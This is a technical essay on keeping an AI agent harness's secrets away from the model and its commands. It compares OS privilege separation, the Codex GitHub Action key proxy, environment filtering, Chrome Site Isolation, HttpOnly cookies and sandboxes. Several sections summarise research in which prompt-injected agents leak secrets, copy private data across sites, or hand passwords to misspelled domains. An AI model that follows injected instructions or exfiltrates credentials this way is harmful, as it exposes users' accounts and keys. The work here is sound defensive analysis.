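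An attacker needs a programming error to take over OpenSSH's child process, and developers can fix that error once they find it. An attacker may be able to take over a model with only the right text in a file. A harness therefore has to assume that its untrusted side could be hostile in any session, even if the software has no bugs.

### Which protections current agents have

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source personal assistants for operating-system protections. OpenClaw, the original of this type, can run shell commands, use online accounts and install skills written by strangers. IronClaw is a version built for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective container. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the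 core of an operating system that controls access to everything else.

They looked for nine protections:

| Protection | Purpose in an operating system | What they found in the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to resources | Programs reach files and devices only through set calls | Skills could choose their own route; NemoClaw restricted file paths and kept credentials out of the agent's direct reach |
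| Process isolation | One program can't read another's memory | Absent from all four |
| Sandboxing | Limits what a program can see and change | NemoClaw enclosed the whole agent and IronClaw some tools; it was off by default in OpenClaw and Nanobot |
| Application privileges | Each program gets only the permissions it needs | Limited, as in IronClaw's four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | Limits where programs can connect | Broad in NemoClaw; an allowlist for tools in IronClaw |
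| Safer programming languages | Prevent common memory errors | IronClaw's core, written in Rust |
| Small trusted core | Leaves less privileged code to review | Nanobot's core loop, under 6,000 lines |
| Protected logs | Programs can't rewrite the record | Mostly simple files that a malicious tool could overwrite |
| Separation of data from instructions | Stops the processor from running data as code | No robust equivalent for language models |

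Pirch and colleagues add that a small core helps only if the code moved out of it has fewer privileges. They also found that all four agents processed input and enforced file access at the same privilege level. The equivalent in OpenSSH would be letting the child process approve its own requests.

The lack of process isolation matters most for secrets that reach the context. When a shell script runs several programs, they can't read each other's memory, and they exchange data only through explicit channels such as pipes and files. An agent's tools have no such separation, because the harness puts the results of all their calls into one shared context. If one tool prints a token, the model can pass it to any later tool, and hostile text in one result can influence every later call. Saltzer and Schroeder warned more generally that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information.

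*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes the same shared context and a related problem with skills. A skill gets all of the agent's privileges when it loads, so a skill that needs only one configuration file can read every file the agent can.

Pirch and colleagues think isolation between tools is feasible. The harness could give each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, and label text by its origin. But an agent chooses its next step from earlier results, so something has to decide which results to pass on, and that decision can be wrong.

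They also tested the agents with 16 kinds of attack. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw and seven against IronClaw, and no agent resisted them all. Attempts to take secrets from environment variables and credential stores succeeded only against OpenClaw, the one agent tested without a sandbox. When the researchers repeated these two attacks with other models, IronClaw blocked both every time. OpenClaw's results varied by model, and both attacks failed with GPT-5.5, although the researchers had not adapted them to that model. A strong model may therefore protect a secret that the harness leaves exposed, but the sandbox blocked both attacks with every model tested.

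Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because they considered their environments more tightly controlled. Five months later, Li and colleagues examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found many of the same gaps. Of 116 operating-system mechanisms, they found a close equivalent in current agents for 11 and none for 65. They tested only 25 of the mechanisms in experiments and judged the rest from documentation and analysis. The list also includes features such as debuggers, so the totals are a poor measure of how well an agent protects credentials.

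In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the three coding agents lacked complete mediation. They placed access checks in individual tools, so a file change that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. Li and colleagues conclude that a check has to sit outside the model and cover every path to the resource. The operating system can provide such a check because its file permissions apply to a process whichever tool started it. This protects the harness's credentials only if the shell command runs with fewer rights than the harness.

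## Why one user account is a weak boundary

Desktop operating systems base most access decisions on the user account, so ordinary permission checks treat a harness on a laptop the same way as the shell commands it starts. A separation between two processes under one account, called a same-user boundary, has to rely on something other than the account.

### What programs under one account share

Files are the simplest case. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the program's source code, reports that Codex can keep its login in a file in the user's home directory, in the system keychain, or only in memory. As with Claude Code's login file, the file's permissions don't stop commands that the agent runs. Codex runs those commands in a sandbox, while its main process stays outside. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page lists sandbox defaults that limit writing and network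 access but not reading, so a command could print the login into the model's context even if it couldn't send it directly to an outside server.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. By default, the program passes copies of them to every program it starts. This is convenient because many command-line tools read their keys from environment variables, but it also means that a test suite gets copies of cloud keys it doesn't need.

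A program also holds secrets in memory while it works. Operating systems have traditionally let a user's processes read and change each other's memory, because debuggers need to do this. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls this a "particularly troubling weakness". In its example, an attacker who takes over a chat program can attach to the same user's browser or SSH session and extract more credentials. A command that an agent runs under that user's account starts with the same access as the chat program.

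The system keychain encrypts its contents, which helps if someone steals the disk or logs in as another user. Once the user has logged in and unlocked the keychain, its protection against the user's own programs depends on the operating system.

### How Linux, macOS and Windows differ

| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A user's programs can open whatever the user can | The same, but some folders need the user's consent | The same, with an optional guard for chosen folders |
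| Process memory | Depends on a system setting and on the target program | Apps built with Apple's hardened runtime normally refuse debuggers | A user's ordinary programs can usually open one another |
| Keychain | Usually open to every program in the session once unlocked | Each item can list the apps that may read it | Any program under the account can usually have an item decrypted |

On Linux, an optional kernel module called Yama can restrict debugging. It has four settings:

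- **0:** a process can attach to any other process of the same user, unless the target has opted out or started with special privileges.
- **1:** a process can attach only to its own descendants, unless the target names another debugger.
- **2:** only a process with a particular administrative power can attach.
- **3:** no process can attach, and the setting can't be changed back while the system is running.

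Setting 1 suits a harness because the commands it runs are its descendants, so it can attach to them but they can't attach to it. Ubuntu uses this setting by default, but other distributions differ, so a harness can't assume it. Yama doesn't restrict access to files. Linux also applies a looser rule to the environment a process started with, so a key passed to the harness as an environment variable is easier to read than one that exists only in the harness's memory.

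Whatever the setting, some programs have Linux block the user's other processes from attaching to them, though the superuser can still attach. The kernel documentation gives ssh-agent as an example.

On macOS, a program needs the user's consent to open folders such as Documents and Desktop. But the system generally attributes a command's access to the terminal application that started it, so a developer who gave the terminal full access has also given it to the agent's commands. The keychain can restrict programs under the same user account through each item's list of trusted apps. If that list includes a general-purpose tool, though, it gives little protection against other programs that can run the tool. Apple treats ways around its consent prompts as security flaws and fixes them, but it has no public list of security boundaries as explicit as Microsoft's.

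Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, last revised in May 2026, define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. If someone finds a serious enough way across a boundary, Microsoft intends to fix it with a security update. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes the separation between users, the separation between virtual machines, and AppContainer, a sandbox for individual applications.

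The criteria also include a process boundary, under which an "unauthorized" process can't access another's code and data. Windows normally authorizes a user's ordinary programs to open one another, so this boundary doesn't normally give a harness the protection it needs. The criteria similarly describe file access as a permission that belongs to a user or group, not to a program.

Microsoft puts several protections in a weaker category, defense in depth. These include Controlled Folder Access; User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes; and Protected Process Light, which shields certain processes from others. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue a security update when someone bypasses one of them, though it may improve the feature in a later version.

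The May revision added a category for keys and credentials that goes further than the user boundary. One entry covers keys that Windows keeps in memory isolated by virtualization. Even an attacker with administrator rights should be unable to export such a key, and Microsoft intends to fix any failure of this protection. Like ssh-agent, this protection suits keys that sign data without leaving their store, but not bearer tokens.

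### How the Codex GitHub Action protects its key

The harness's designers have more freedom on a build server than on a laptop, because they can change accounts and rights before the agent starts. OpenAI does this in a component that runs Codex inside GitHub's automation service, for example to review every new pull request. The pull request may come from a stranger, and the machine that runs the job, called a runner, receives an OpenAI API key. On GitHub's hosted Linux runners, the default user can use `sudo` to become superuser without a password.

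OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* page and the project's other documentation describe the following arrangement:

1. The workflow takes the API key from GitHub's store of secrets and passes it to the action.
2. The action starts a small proxy that holds the key.
3. By default, the action then takes away the user's ability to become superuser.
4. It starts Codex and tells it to send model requests to the proxy, on the same machine.
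5. The proxy adds the key to each request and forwards it to OpenAI.
6. Codex finishes, and a separate job posts its final message as a comment.

In the project's README example, the job that runs Codex can only read the repository, and a second job has permission to post. An injected instruction could change what Codex writes in its review, but Codex couldn't use the second job's token to do anything else.

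According to OpenAI's *codex-responses-api-proxy* page, the proxy accepts only requests for a model response and, optionally, a shutdown request. It replaces any incoming authorization header with its own. It reads the key from standard input, so the key doesn't have to be in its environment. It also erases the temporary copy it makes while reading the key, and tries to prevent the operating system from writing the key to disk.

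OpenAI designed the proxy to run under a privileged user, so that an unprivileged one can't inspect or tamper with it. All of its care with memory depends on that difference in privilege. The action offers four settings, which it calls safety strategies, for how much privilege Codex keeps:

| Strategy | What changes | Does it protect the key? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drop-sudo` (default) | Codex runs as the default user, who can no longer become superuser | Yes, because Codex lacks the rights to inspect the proxy's memory | Later steps in the job lose those rights too |
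| `unprivileged-user` | Codex runs under another account that the workflow names | Yes, if that account has no route to administrator rights | Someone has to create the account and give it access to the project |
| `read-only` | Codex can't change files or use the network directly | Not by itself, because Codex keeps its administrator rights | It protects the files, not the proxy's memory |
| `unsafe` | Nothing | No | OpenAI recommends it only if the user fully trusts the prompt |

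Read-only access without a network isn't enough to protect a key, because stealing one requires reading, not writing. Many developers expect these restrictions to be enough, according to OpenAI's *Security* page for the project. Linux presents a lot of information about running processes as files, and a superuser can read far more of it than an ordinary user. If a sandbox allows all reading, a process inside it with superuser rights can therefore read the proxy's memory.

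The lack of network access doesn't keep the key on the machine either. Codex's final message leaves the machine by design, and in the example workflow it becomes a comment on the pull request. If the key got into that message, anyone who could see the pull request could copy it.

Removing administrator rights has required more than disabling one command. In the October 2025 README, `drop-sudo` only revoked the user's `sudo` membership. By September 2026, OpenAI had extended it on Linux to remove access to the sockets of services that run as superuser, including Docker, which manages containers. A user who can send commands to Docker can often use it to do things that only a superuser could do directly. `drop-sudo` now also removes extra group memberships and individual superuser privileges, and prevents programs that Codex starts from regaining privileges on the host.

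These changes last for the rest of the job, and on a company's own machine they can outlast it. OpenAI therefore recommends disposable machines. It also recommends running Codex as the last step of a job, since Codex may leave processes running or alter files that a later, more privileged step would execute. If a workflow needs administrator rights afterwards, it should continue in a fresh job on another machine.

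Windows runners get none of this protection because the action has no supported sandbox on Windows. It accepts only `unsafe` there and stops if the workflow specifies anything else.

Even in the default setup, Codex can use the key through the proxy without reading it. OpenAI warns that if a project lets anyone trigger the workflow, strangers may use its quota for their own tasks. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start a run.

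### Filtering environment variables

On a laptop, running the agent under a second account is less convenient, so harnesses rely more on partial measures. The simplest is to remove secrets from the environment before starting a command, which OpenAI added to Codex in May 2025. Until then, a command inside Codex's macOS sandbox could print the API key that Codex was using.

The filter removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, regardless of case. It runs before the user's own exclusion rules, and another setting can restrict the environment to a list of permitted names. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that a tool that needs `GITHUB_TOKEN` reports only that authentication failed, with no sign that Codex removed the token. A developer may then turn off the whole filter to get one tool working.

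The filter also misses secrets in variables whose names don't match, such as `PGPASSWORD`, which always contains a password, and `DATABASE_URL`, which often does. Starting from a short list of harmless variables is safer, because forgetting a variable then breaks a tool instead of leaking a secret. Descriptions of Codex's default differ. The May 2025 commit gave a small core set as the starting environment, while Vaughan's April 2026 article gave the full one, so a team that relies on the setting should specify it.

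Filtering what a command inherits doesn't help if the command can find the same values in a file. Codex can take a snapshot of the user's shell so its commands have the same shortcuts and settings as the user's terminal. OpenAI's commit introducing the feature describes saving the shell environment in a file under Codex's folder and loading that file for every command. *fix(core) shell_snapshot multiline exports* (Hurd, 2026) describes a later patch that improved how snapshots handle variables that span several lines.

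In July 2026, issues 30971 and 32327 in the project's tracker reported that these snapshots contained secrets in plain text. According to Vaughan's *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, the code left out only two variables, which record the current and previous folders, and saved the rest, including API keys and database addresses. The commits confirm that Codex saves the environment to disk, but the claim that it left out only two variables rests on Vaughan's account of the two issues. The second issue included a proposed patch to exclude well-known credential variables and any whose names fit common patterns.

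Vaughan traces the problem to two parts of Codex that developers designed separately. One removed secrets from the environment of new commands, and the other wrote the environment to disk without that filter. Vaughan suggests tightening the permissions on the snapshot folder in the meantime, but notes that this blocks only other accounts, and that the agent and MCP servers running as the same user can still read the folder.

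### Denying reads of credential files

A harness can also use its sandbox to block access to particular files. Unlike a rule in the harness's file tool, the block applies to shell commands and everything they start. Two processes under the same account can have different rights if one of them is in a sandbox.

The protection depends on which files the rule covers. In a guide for staff and students, the University of Vermont says the most common mistake with Claude Code's built-in sandbox is assuming that it restricts everything Claude reads. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert likewise says that the default settings limit writing much more tightly than reading.

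Anthropic has since added a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading credential files and secret environment variables. According to Arrange Act Assert, it arrived in version 2.1.187, and the user names the files to block. The blog treats it as a minimum. The setting would stop a careless or injected command from reading the usual cloud credentials file. It would not protect a copy stored under another name, such as a file of shell snapshots, which few people would think to list.

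Blocking can also break ordinary work. A command that needs an SSH key to push a branch fails if the sandbox hides the key. The developer then has to let a trusted component do the push, or give the command access to the key again.

A separate account protects a secret only if the harness doesn't give that account permission to read it. Codex's Windows sandbox had read access to the folder for SSH keys and a few other folders until OpenAI (2026) removed it in February 2026. The stated reason was that OpenSSH warns when any other user can read a private key.

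### Hardening the process that holds the key

The harness can also make its own memory harder to read. OpenAI wrote start-up measures that prevent debuggers from attaching, turn off the memory dumps that a crashing program can leave on disk, and remove environment variables that could make the program load someone else's code. On Linux, the measures use the same opt-out as ssh-agent.

OpenAI added these measures to the Codex command-line program in the autumn of 2025 and removed them in January 2026. The third measure removed some variables that tell programs where to find software libraries, so scientific programs run by Codex fell back on slower libraries without reporting an error. Fitch traced the cause in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* and measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the measures in place and 0.239 seconds without them. OpenAI acknowledges slowdowns of ten times or more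 in its release notes.

OpenAI said it had added the hardening as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known flaw. The fix removed all three measures from the command-line program, although only one had caused the slowdown. OpenAI said it would probably bring back a version that passed the library settings on to commands. It kept all three measures in the API proxy, where they can't slow down the agent's tools because the proxy runs no commands for the agent.

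A small separate process is therefore easier to harden than a whole harness. But hardening protects only that process's memory, so an attacker can still get the key if it is also in a file that the agent can open. An agent with superuser rights could also get around most of these measures, which is why the GitHub action removes those rights.

### Chrome's attempt to protect secrets within one account

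Google faced a similar problem with Chrome on Windows. Chrome stores cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and a thief who copies one can often get into the website account without a password. Chrome used to encrypt these cookies through a Windows service tied to the user's Windows account. This protected them from other users, but malicious software running under the same Windows account could use the same service to decrypt them.

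In July 2024, Google introduced app-bound encryption in Chrome 127. A separate service with system privileges helps encrypt the data and records which application requested the encryption. When a program later requests decryption, the service checks that it is the same application. Google began with cookies and planned to extend the protection to passwords and payment details.

Google acknowledged that software with system privileges, or software that inserted its own code into Chrome, could still get the data. It also said the encryption was tied to one computer, so it didn't suit companies whose employees' browser profiles move between machines. Google wanted to force thieves into actions that legitimate programs rarely take and that antivirus software could notice.

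Within a few months, the makers of several password-stealing programs were advertising ways around it. Google had expected them to move to more visible techniques, such as inserting code into the browser or reading its memory. Chrome kept the feature. Google has also developed a way to tie a login session to a key in the computer's security chip, so a copied cookie soon stops working.

App-bound encryption can be read as a failure, since criminals adapted quickly and ordinary users still lost their cookies. Under Microsoft's definitions, a feature that attackers can bypass without crossing a boundary is at best defense in depth, so it is a mistake to build a harness that relies on one to protect a valuable key. App-bound encryption can also be read as a partial success, because a thief who once needed a few lines of ordinary code now needs more privilege or a riskier method, and some thieves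 will fail or get caught.

Both are reasonable, and for an agent the choice depends on the source of the danger. A test that prints its whole environment leaks secrets by accident, so a filter on variable names will often stop the leak completely. But an attacker who has studied a popular harness can write instructions that exploit its particular gaps. A capable model that persists with a task can easily try one route after another, and on a developer's laptop there may be nobody watching for the unusual behaviour that Google wanted to provoke.

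In its documentation for running agents in hosted environments, OpenAI warns developers that code written by the agent can read the key inside the environment. It therefore gives the environment a key that can only connect environments to the service, and tells developers to keep the application's main API key outside.

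## What browser security offers

A web browser downloads programs from strangers and runs them on a machine where the user may be logged in to bank, work and email accounts. Browser designers have spent almost two decades keeping those programs away from the user's credentials while still letting web pages use the accounts, and a harness has to do much the same with a model.

### One privileged process and many sandboxed ones

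Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source browser. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) states that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of Chromium's size, and that a browser spends most of its time on untrusted and possibly malicious input. Most browsers at the time ran as a single process, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the code that draws pages could often do anything the user could.

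In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Chromium splits the browser into two parts, a design they compare to OpenSSH's privilege separation. The privileged part, now usually called the browser process, acts for the user. It stores the cookies and the password database and handles files, windows and the network. The renderer process acts for the web, running pages' scripts and decoding their text and images inside a sandbox that blocks almost all direct access to the user's files. In the original design, each tab had roughly one renderer.

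The division puts the most bug-prone work in the sandbox. To show a website's icon, for example, the browser process downloads the image, passes it to a renderer to decode, and gets back plain pixels. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder therefore gains control of only the renderer.

File uploads work without an extra permission prompt. The browser process displays the file picker, and the user's choice gives the renderer the right to upload only that file. A harness could treat a file the user attaches to a message the same way.

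Barth and colleagues tested the design against 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in one year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in Chromium's sandboxed part and 11 in the privileged part. Eight of those 11 came from poor checking of the values passed in operating system calls. More sandboxing wouldn't have helped with these eight, because the browser eventually has to make such calls.

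The 2008 design protected the user's files but didn't protect websites from one another. The browser process relied on each renderer to keep sites apart, so an attacker who took over one renderer could get every site's cookies and every saved password. The privileged browser process held the passwords but gave them to any renderer that requested them. A harness would have the same weakness if its credential vault returned any secret to any caller.

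### The same-origin rule and Site Isolation

Renderers had to enforce the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. A page's origin is its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script can read data from pages with the same origin as its own, and the browser normally blocks it from reading anything else. Because of this rule, a user can have a bank's website open in one tab and an unsafe site in another.

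In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks on processors. A modern processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and a script can use precise timing to infer data from its own process's memory. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation* page, this works even if Chrome has no bugs. Checks inside a renderer could therefore no longer protect one site's secrets from another site's script if both shared the same memory.

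*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares three responses to Spectre attacks. Browser makers first gave scripts less precise clocks, but attackers can build other clocks or amplify the signal. Browser makers also changed how browsers compile scripts, which slowed some work by up to 15% and still didn't cover every variant of the attack. The third response is to assume that a script can read everything in its process and to keep other sites' secrets out of that process. Chrome adopted this one, then dropped the compiler changes and restored the precise clocks. The Hacker News (2021) reports that Mozilla came to the same conclusion for Firefox.

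Under Site Isolation, each renderer process only handles pages from one site. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, runs in a different process even though it appears on the same page. The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to, and uses it to decide whether to grant requests for cookies, stored data and saved passwords. It can shut down a renderer that requests another site's data.

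Separate processes weren't enough. Pages often include images and scripts from other sites, so a hostile page could request a private document as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the document would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome now checks such responses before they reach the renderer and blocks those it can confirm are web pages or one of two common data formats.

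Reis and colleagues found that, among real users, total memory use rose by 9 to 13% and pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. A page with frames from many sites used 89% more memory when tested alone, but people usually have several tabs open, and pages from the same site can share a process. Engineering was the larger burden. The work took five years and added or changed about 450,000 lines of code, partly because features such as searching within a page had relied on one process having access to every frame.

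A harness that runs the model's scripts inside the process that holds its API key is in the same position as Chrome before Site Isolation. Any check in that process may fail, so the key belongs in a process that never runs code for the model. This separation should be much easier for a harness than it was for Chrome, because a harness has only a handful of secrets to separate and its designers can plan for it from the start.

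Site Isolation has limits too. It separates sites, which are broader than origins, so two subdomains of one company can share a process. It also depends on the operating system and the hardware to keep processes apart. They don't adequately separate two ordinary processes under one user account, but Chrome's renderers are better separated because each one runs in a sandbox.

### HttpOnly cookies: a credential the page uses but can't read

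A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and that the browser returns with later requests. One that keeps a user logged in is usually a bearer token. Websites can mark such a cookie HttpOnly, and it then works as follows:

1. The user submits a password, and the server replies with a session cookie marked HttpOnly.
2. The browser stores the cookie outside the page. In Chrome, it never enters the renderer process.
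3. If a script on the page requests the page's cookies, the browser leaves this one out.
4. When the user clicks a link or a script contacts the site, code outside the renderer adds the cookie to the request.
5. The server accepts the cookie and returns the data, which the page can read.

The HttpOnly cookie, which scripts on a page cannot read, is the closest precedent for a credential that an agent uses but never sees. The page corresponds to the untrusted side of a harness, and the browser process corresponds to the trusted part that holds the secret. The browser also sends the cookie only with requests to the site it belongs to, which is an early form of origin binding.

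Suppose an attacker inserts a hostile script into a shop's website. The script can't copy the cookie, but it can send requests to the shop, and the browser will add the cookie to them. The script could download the customer's order history or change the delivery address. As with a key in ssh-agent, the attacker can use the cookie only while they have access, which in this case ends when the customer closes the page. Barth and colleagues therefore call HttpOnly a partial mitigation. A page on a different site may also be able to trigger a request that carries the cookie, which makes the browser a confused deputy. Websites need further defences against such requests.

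The server also has to keep the session token out of the page, because any script there could read it. An agent would likewise learn its credential if a service repeated it in a reply.

HttpOnly does not protect the password, which the user types into the page before the cookie exists. It protects the cookie only from scripts in the browser, not from malware or an agent's commands running under the user's account.

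### Sessions tied to a device key

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is Google's way of making a copied cookie less useful. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome generates a key pair when the user logs in and stores the private key on the device. On Windows, Chrome uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that signs data without releasing the key. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove it still has the private key to get a new one.

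Under Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it from another machine. Malware that remains on the victim's computer is harder to stop, since it may be able to act through the browser or copy each new cookie. AppSec Adventures' *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) therefore overstates the protection slightly when it describes stolen cookies as useless. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the feature reduces the risk of session theft.

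Chrome for Windows received DBSC in early 2026. Google's posts differ on whether it arrived in Chrome 145 (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*) or Chrome 146 (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). In the second post, Google also promises macOS support in a later release. On 28 May, Google made DBSC generally available on Windows and turned it on by default for users of Workspace, its office service for organizations. Other websites have to add support for DBSC before it protects their users.

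The same technique would work for an agent's session tokens. If the service supported it and the key stayed outside the sandbox, a token stolen from inside would soon be useless.

### An agent acts across every site

The same-origin rule restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab into another, or an agent from doing so when it operates the browser for that person. What the agent reads on one site stays in the model's context when the agent moves to the next.

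Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers and browser extensions with built-in agents in January and February 2026. All seven could work with pages as the logged-in user saw them. ChatGPT Atlas (in agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet could also read frames from other origins. Firefox was the most restrictive and gave its agent only the text of the outer page.

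In Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that hostile text in a page could make the agent copy private content across the boundary between a page and an embedded frame. The browser still enforced the same-origin rule, but the agent had access to both sides, so only the model's resistance to prompt injection kept their content separate. The agents in the other three products had the same access, although the researchers' simple injection attempts failed there. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack.

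*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measured how often data crosses between sites. An agent handled made-up private data on one page, then visited a second page that contained hostile instructions. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the agent entered the data into an imitation Google Form in at least 81% of runs. On an imitation Reddit page, the rate was 3–42%, depending on the type of data, and automatically refining the instructions raised the range to 31–73%. Newer models may do better.

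Without hostile instructions, the agent never carried data between separate pages. But when a page contained a private frame from another site and the user asked the agent to summarize the page in a text box, it copied private data every time. No attacker was involved, and the model did roughly what the user had asked.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence that applies the same-origin rule to the agent. It labels data with its origin and gives the same label to any text the model writes from that data. If the agent tries to enter that text on a page with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. The defence eliminated the violations in their tests and added 2 to 6% to running time. It still relies on users to read each question before approving.

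Labels on text may also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. In an example from *AgentTell* (2026), an agent learned of the user's role in an organization, which the user had asked it to keep private, and later registered the user for an event. Agents that had read about the role chose the matching registration route in 90.3% of sessions. Such choices are unlikely to expose a long random key, but they could expose a fact about an account.

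Google restricts which sites the agent can reach during a task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists, one of origins the agent may read and one of origins where it may also click and type. A separate component, which never sees web page content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from origins outside the lists. The first version used only the second list, so the agent could write to every site it could read. Even with both lists, private data can pass between two sites that the task needs.

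The agent's own secrets need protection from web pages as well. In *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues examined nine agentic browsers and extensions. In all nine, an attacker who had taken over a page's renderer could misuse the channels to the agent's privileged part, which exposed data such as conversation histories and API keys. They recommend checking where each instruction comes from and limiting what a renderer can request from storage.

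### How browser agents handle passwords

The simplest way to log in without telling the agent the password is for the user to take over at the login page. This keeps the password out of the chat, but the model may still receive it if the agent keeps reading the page. Password fields display dots, so a screenshot normally doesn't reveal the password. But the page's underlying structure contains the actual text, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could both read it. A safe handover therefore has to stop the agent from reading the page until the password is gone.

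A password manager can fill the field instead. In Chrome, the user must confirm before the agent signs in through Google Password Manager, and Parker says the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

With 1Password for Claude, launched in July 2026 (MacRumors, 2026), Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in a login through a separate channel. 1Password first shows the user which saved login Claude has requested, and the user can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to Anthropic, after filling in the login, 1Password checks that no credentials remain exposed on the page and clears the fields if the login failed. Claude learns the name of the saved item, the username, the site and whether the login worked, according to Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?*

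The product needs a Mac and doesn't support passkeys, and logging in through another account, such as a Google account, may not work. The descriptions of its security here come mostly from the companies that make it. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* calls it an open question whether the design will withstand prompt injection.

A page can expose a password even if the harness hides it from the model. *LoginTrap* (2026) cites research showing that malicious scripts and browser extensions can read a password once a password manager has filled it in. It therefore matters a great deal which page receives the password, and models are poor at judging this. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents that had received a password and found that they rarely checked the destination unless told to. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the password to sites with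 misspelled names in 9.4% of cases, and to sites with the right name but no encryption in 90.6%. A browser's origin check would catch both problems because it compares the scheme (http or https) as well as the site's name.

A password manager can use ordinary code to compare a page's address with the one saved for a login. 1Password suggests a login only if the two match, though users can search for another item and approve it anyway.

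After login, the session cookie gives the agent access to whatever the account shows. An email account may contain sign-in codes for other services, and a developer's settings page may display an API key. If the agent opens a page that shows either secret, the secret enters the model's context as page text or in a screenshot, even if the password never did.

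## Where the harness sits relative to the sandbox

A browser keeps cookies out of the process that runs a page's scripts. A harness can protect its credentials similarly by running the model's commands in a sandbox and keeping the credentials outside. Designers must also decide where the harness itself should run, since it uses the credentials but has to work closely with the sandboxed code.

### Four kinds of isolation

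Most agents run code in an operating-system sandbox, a container, a container protected by gVisor, or a virtual machine. These options differ in how much of the host machine the code shares.

An operating-system sandbox runs a command as an ordinary process on the host, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the limits also apply to every program the command starts. The command can reach the network only through a proxy that checks the destination. It still shares the host's kernel and can read any of the user's files that no rule hides. These sandboxes start quickly, but some tools fail in them. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the proxy.

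A container gives code its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. For secrets, its main advantage over an operating-system sandbox is that it starts without the user's files, so a developer's cloud keys are absent unless somebody mounts or copies them in. But somebody has to build and maintain an image with all the tools the agent needs. The host's kernel also still handles the container's requests. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them.

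gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel. An attacker would have to exploit gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Some calls still reach the host, and for that reason *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of containers run in lightweight virtual machines. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which sets out a security design for healthcare agents, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. That is little next to the 0.5 to 3 seconds a model takes to respond, although a large build that reads thousands of files would feel it more.

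A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. They share the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. An attacker who controls the virtual machine's kernel still has to break out of the hypervisor to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code, creates microVMs that emulate only a few devices, so there is less to attack. According to Anthropic, Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of memory beyond what the microVM's own kernel and programs need. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents, where one server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

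*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights, compared with about 6 for Wang and Zheng's own tool. The order depends on the setup, since Huang and colleagues report that their microVMs start more slowly than their containers. Start-up time matters much more when a harness creates a new sandbox for every command than when one sandbox lasts for the whole session, because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

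The four can be ranked by strength only approximately. Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the quality of the hypervisor and its emulated devices. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, leaves the comparison with Seatbelt as an open research question because the answer depends on the assumed attacker.

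Keeping a harness's secrets depends more on what goes inside the sandbox than on which technology the sandbox uses. Code in a very well-built virtual machine can still read a key that somebody put there.

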